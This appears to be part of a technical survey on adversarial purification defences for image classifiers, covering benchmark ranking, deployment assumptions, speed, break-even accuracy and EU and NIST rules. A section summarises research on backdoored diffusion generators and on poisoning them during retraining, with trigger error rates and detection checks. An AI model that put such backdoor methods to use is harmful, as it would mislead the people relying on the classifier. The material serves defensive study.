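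It is hard to decide when two defences use equal amounts of information, because labels, generator weights and knowledge of the attack have no common unit. A hand-built filter may use no training images yet depend on decades of research into photographs. If defences were grouped into narrow categories, each would contain few entries, but broad categories would encourage developers to look for loopholes. Under the extra-data mark, a network trained on 300 million synthetic images can already appear in the same category as one trained on none.

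The alternative is to rank all defences together and disclose what information each one used. This suits people who have to choose a defence, because a company that can legally download a good generator has no reason to ignore it just to make the comparison between algorithms fair. However, readers tend to remember a defence's rank and overlook the information it used.

An open ranking also needs reliable attacks, which disclosure doesn't provide. Croce and colleagues describe an earlier project, RobustML, that collected claims about defences along with independent attacks on them. It required no baseline attack and relied on volunteers, who did not submit tests often enough to keep it up to date. They restricted the entries to their own benchmark, RobustBench, instead of relying on adaptive tests, which they note are time-consuming and by definition not standardised.

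The better default is to rank all defences and disclose what information each one uses, provided that each has been tested with an attack adapted to it. Defences without such a test could appear in a separate, unranked list. RobustBench already lets readers search by features such as network architecture. Adding columns for generators, labels and tuning data would let readers compare only defences that use the same information.

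Testing whether purifiers generalise better because they lack a generator requires comparing systems that differ only in whether they have one. Public rankings of finished systems rarely contain such pairs.

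## What the assumptions mean for deployment

Anything a purifier relies on in a test has to stay true for as long as the purifier is in use:

| The purifier relies on | What has to stay true |
|---|---|
| A pretrained generator | New inputs resemble its training images, and its supplier is trustworthy |
| The classifier's features | The purifier's settings still suit the classifier after every update |
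| Knowledge of the attack | Attackers keep to the assumed type and size of change |
| A hand-built assumption | The content that determines the label is simpler or coarser than the perturbation |

A generator can stop matching the incoming data without any visible fault. If customers buy new cameras or a shop adds new products, the generator still moves images towards those it was trained on. An operator can watch for this by classifying a sample of inputs both with and without the purifier. If attacks are rare, a growing number of disagreements between the two results suggests that the purifier is damaging genuine images. A wave of attacks would also increase disagreements, so someone has to look at the images to find the cause.

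### Tampered generators

Training a diffusion model from scratch takes a lot of computing time, so many installers will download one. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, cite a model of bedroom photographs that took more than two weeks to train on eight professional graphics cards. They altered diffusion models, as a malicious supplier could, to purify most images normally but produce a purified image that misleads the classifier when the input contains a faint trigger pattern. The supplier doesn't need access to the classifier, because a trigger prepared on a substitute network often works on others.

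These are the results for one diffusion model on CIFAR-10:

| Measurement | Original model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Errors on images with the trigger | 11.6% | 81.7% |

An installer who measured only standard and robust accuracy would have little reason to be suspicious. The AutoAttack figures are far above those from stronger tests of diffusion purifiers, so the attack was probably computed without the purifier. This omission doesn't affect the other two rows.

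Tampering can also defeat randomised smoothing. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the share of trigger images with a correct certified label fell from 59.8% to 8.7%. The proof behind the certificates still holds, but it does not guarantee that the certified label is correct.

Updating a generator creates a second opportunity for tampering. Li and colleagues continued training an untampered model on CIFAR-10 images, some of which contained the trigger. When 0.3% of the images (150 of 50,000) contained it, the error rate on trigger images rose to 41.5%. At 1%, the error rate was 74.9%, and accuracy on clean images stayed near 89%. A service that retrains its generator on customers' uploads would let outsiders supply such images.

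Existing checks for tampered models are only partly effective. Li and colleagues ran clean images through the full noising and denoising process and measured how much the resulting labels varied. The labels varied less with tampered models. This difference was clear when the tampering aimed at one specific wrong label, but when any wrong label would do, the results for tampered and original models overlapped. A robust classifier reduced the error rate on trigger images to 22.2%, but the rate rose to 49.5% when the attacker had prepared for one. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) develops checks for installers who know nothing about the trigger.

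A purification defence also depends on the security of the software around the model. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes how a compromised random number generator could reach a diffusion system through a software package, a container image or a script from a model hub. In a purifier, this could expose the random draws that the defender needs to keep secret. A model-free purifier that relies on random draws has the same weakness, and leaving out the generative model does not protect against a tampered classifier.

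### Running time

A hand-built prior needs no supplier of weights and no retraining, but it can be slow. Lin and colleagues timed three defences on single images. The last column converts their CIFAR-10 times into the number of images one graphics card could process in a day, one at a time:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 images per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 0.002 s | 0.005 s | 43 million |
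| Diffusion purification | 1.49 s | 5.11 s | 58,000 |
| TNP | 12.39 s | 14.10 s | 7,000 |

The CIFAR-10 comparison puts TNP at a disadvantage because TNP enlarges each image to 256 by 256 pixels, while the diffusion purifier works at 32 by 32. On ImageNet, where both work at 256 by 256, TNP takes 2.8 times as long as the diffusion purifier, compared with 8.3 times on CIFAR-10. Not all model-free purifiers are slow, since blurring and JPEG compression don't need TNP's slow fitting process.

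Liu and colleagues report that ZeroPur processes about 30 CIFAR-10 images a second with ResNet-18 and four with the larger WideResNet. They used a different graphics card from the one used for TNP, so the comparison between the two methods is approximate.

Diffusion purifiers have also become much faster. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) reports about 0.2 seconds for an ImageNet image, compared with 53 seconds for DiffPure. DBLP trains a network to turn the noisy image into a clean one in very few steps, and gives it a map of the image's edges so that less detail is lost. The 53 seconds is ten times the figure for diffusion purification in the table above, so timings from different papers are only a rough guide.

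DBLP is fast but has more dependencies, since it uses a generator, a classifier and knowledge of the attack. It starts from Stable Diffusion v1.5, a large public image generator, and continues the training with attacks of 4/255 against a ResNet-50 classifier. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 74.8% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Under a ten-step attack at 8/255 that accounts for the diffusion process, it was 63.0% with ResNet-50 and 38.2% with a vision transformer, a different type of classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* notes that this ten-step attack doesn't average over random draws, which makes it weaker against purifiers that use randomness.

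### When a purifier raises average accuracy

A purifier lowers accuracy on clean images and raises it on attacked ones, so its overall effect depends on how many inputs are attacked. In the CIFAR-10 test of Lin and colleagues, an ordinary classifier had 94.73% standard and 0% robust accuracy. With TNP it had 82.23% and 55.27%. If p is the share of inputs that are attacked, the two systems have the same average accuracy when

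(1 − p) × 94.73 = (1 − p) × 82.23 + p × 55.27.

This gives p = 12.50 / (12.50 + 55.27), or 18.4%. TNP raises average accuracy only if more than 18.4% of inputs are adversarial. Since 55.27% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, the true break-even point may be higher. If a stronger attack cut robust accuracy to 20%, the break-even point would be 38.5%.

The same calculation works for other CIFAR-10 defences:

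| Defence | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNP, as reported | 82.23% | 55.27% | 18.4% |
| TNP, if a stronger attack succeeds | 82.23% | 20% | 38.5% |
| DiffPure, as first reported | 89.02% | 70.64% | 7.5% |
| DiffPure, under a stronger attack | 89.02% | 45.83% | 11.1% |
| Robust classifier without a purifier | 92.16% | 67.73% | 3.7% |

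The robust classifier beats TNP with an ordinary classifier on both measures and runs thousands of times faster. Anyone who can obtain such a classifier has little reason to choose TNP with an ordinary one, unless they expect kinds of attack that the robust classifier was not trained on.

Average accuracy treats all errors as equally costly. Suppose instead that an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as one on a clean input. TNP then breaks even when

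p / (1 − p) = 12.50 / (k × 55.27).

| Cost of an error under attack, relative to other errors | Break-even share, TNP as reported | Break-even share, robust accuracy of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 69% | 86% |
| Equal | 18.4% | 38.5% |
| 10 times | 2.2% | 5.9% |
| 100 times | 0.23% | 0.62% |

If 5% of inputs are attacked and k is 10, TNP lowers average accuracy but reduces the total harm from errors, provided its reported robust accuracy is correct. If its robust accuracy is instead 20%, TNP increases the total harm.

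The calculation also treats p as fixed, but attackers respond to defences. They may give up when a purifier blocks them, or submit many more images until one gets through.

### Three settings

Which assumptions hold depends on where the images come from and who can change them. Consider a service that labels customers' photographs, a hospital that classifies scans, and a filter that blocks banned images on a public website:

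| Assumption | Photo service | Hospital | Upload filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are enough images to train a generator | Yes | No | Probably |
| New images resemble the training images | Mostly | Not after a scanner change | Not if attackers choose unusual ones |
| The label does not depend on fine detail | Mostly | Doubtful | Depends on the image |
| The attack's type and size are known | No | No | No |
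| Attacks are rare | Probably | Probably | No |
| TNP is fast enough | No | For single images | No |

The photo service is the deployment best suited to a generator. A company with millions of customers' photographs can train its own generator on the kind of image it expects, without an outside supplier, as long as it screens the uploads it uses for retraining. TNP would be impractical at this scale. At the CIFAR-10 speeds above, processing a million photographs a day would occupy about 143 graphics cards with TNP and 17 with diffusion purification, while a robust classifier would need one card for about half an hour. But few customers have a reason to attack the labels in their own albums. The share of attacked inputs is probably below every break-even point that counts all errors equally, so the service would get the highest average accuracy with no defence.

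The hospital has the strongest case for leaving out the generator. A few hundred scans are unlikely to be enough to train one, and a generator trained at another hospital may remove normal texture from a new scanner's images. ZeroPur could have the same problem, because its classifier was trained on the old scanner's images. A filter isn't trained on those images, so it can't become outdated in this way. But it might erase a small calcium deposit that the diagnosis depends on, so the hospital would have to test it on every new scanner.

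Running time is less of an obstacle here. At its ImageNet speed, TNP could purify 300 X-rays in a little over an hour, but a 500-slice CT scan would take about two hours. Accuracy on clean scans matters more, since nearly all scans will be clean and an error on any of them can harm a patient. A drop in clean accuracy like TNP's 12.5 points on CIFAR-10 would be hard to justify.

Unlike the other two, the hospital controls the path from scanner to classifier, so it could also use digital signatures. The scanner would sign each image, and the classifier's software would reject any image that no longer matched its signature. This would catch changes made after the scan without altering genuine images.

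The upload filter faces attackers who choose the type of change, can try repeatedly and may know which defences are common. Keeping the purifier secret would help little. In tests reported in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacks of size 4/255 prepared on one public purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against eight others. Switching at random between purifiers may not help either, according to the paper, since one adversarial example can work against several of them.

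Robust classifiers did better than the purifiers in the same paper. Attacks of 4/255 succeeded on 14% to 42% of images when the attacker knew the classifier completely, and on 5.8% on average when the attacker had prepared them on a different robust classifier. The comparison somewhat favours the robust classifiers, because the attacks on them ran for only 10 steps instead of 40 and the purifiers all protected a classifier that the attacker knew. Still, a robust classifier is the better starting point for the filter. It may fail against a patch or a warp, so the operator also needs measures that do not depend on the type of attack, such as limiting repeated attempts and having people review doubtful images.

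### Legal requirements and standards

Some operators in the European Union will have a legal duty to consider adversarial examples. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. "Where appropriate", this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use adversarial examples, poisoned training data or tampered pretrained components.

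Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy and prescribes no test attack, though it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the standards that will specify the details.

Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This is presumably the accuracy with the purifier in place, which for TNP in the example above would be 82.23% instead of 94.73%. The clause on pretrained components may not cover a tampered generator, because it refers to components "used in training" and a purifier's generator is used only after the classifier has been trained. However, the article's general requirement of resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs probably does cover it.

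These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. This would include the hospital's classifier if it counts as a medical device. An ordinary photo-labelling service is unlikely to be high-risk.

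The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. The 2025 edition lists three classes of defence against adversarial examples that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. It does not list purification on its own. NIST notes that all three classes sacrifice some accuracy for robustness and require more computation, and it regards how to design models that resist these attacks without losing accuracy as an open problem.
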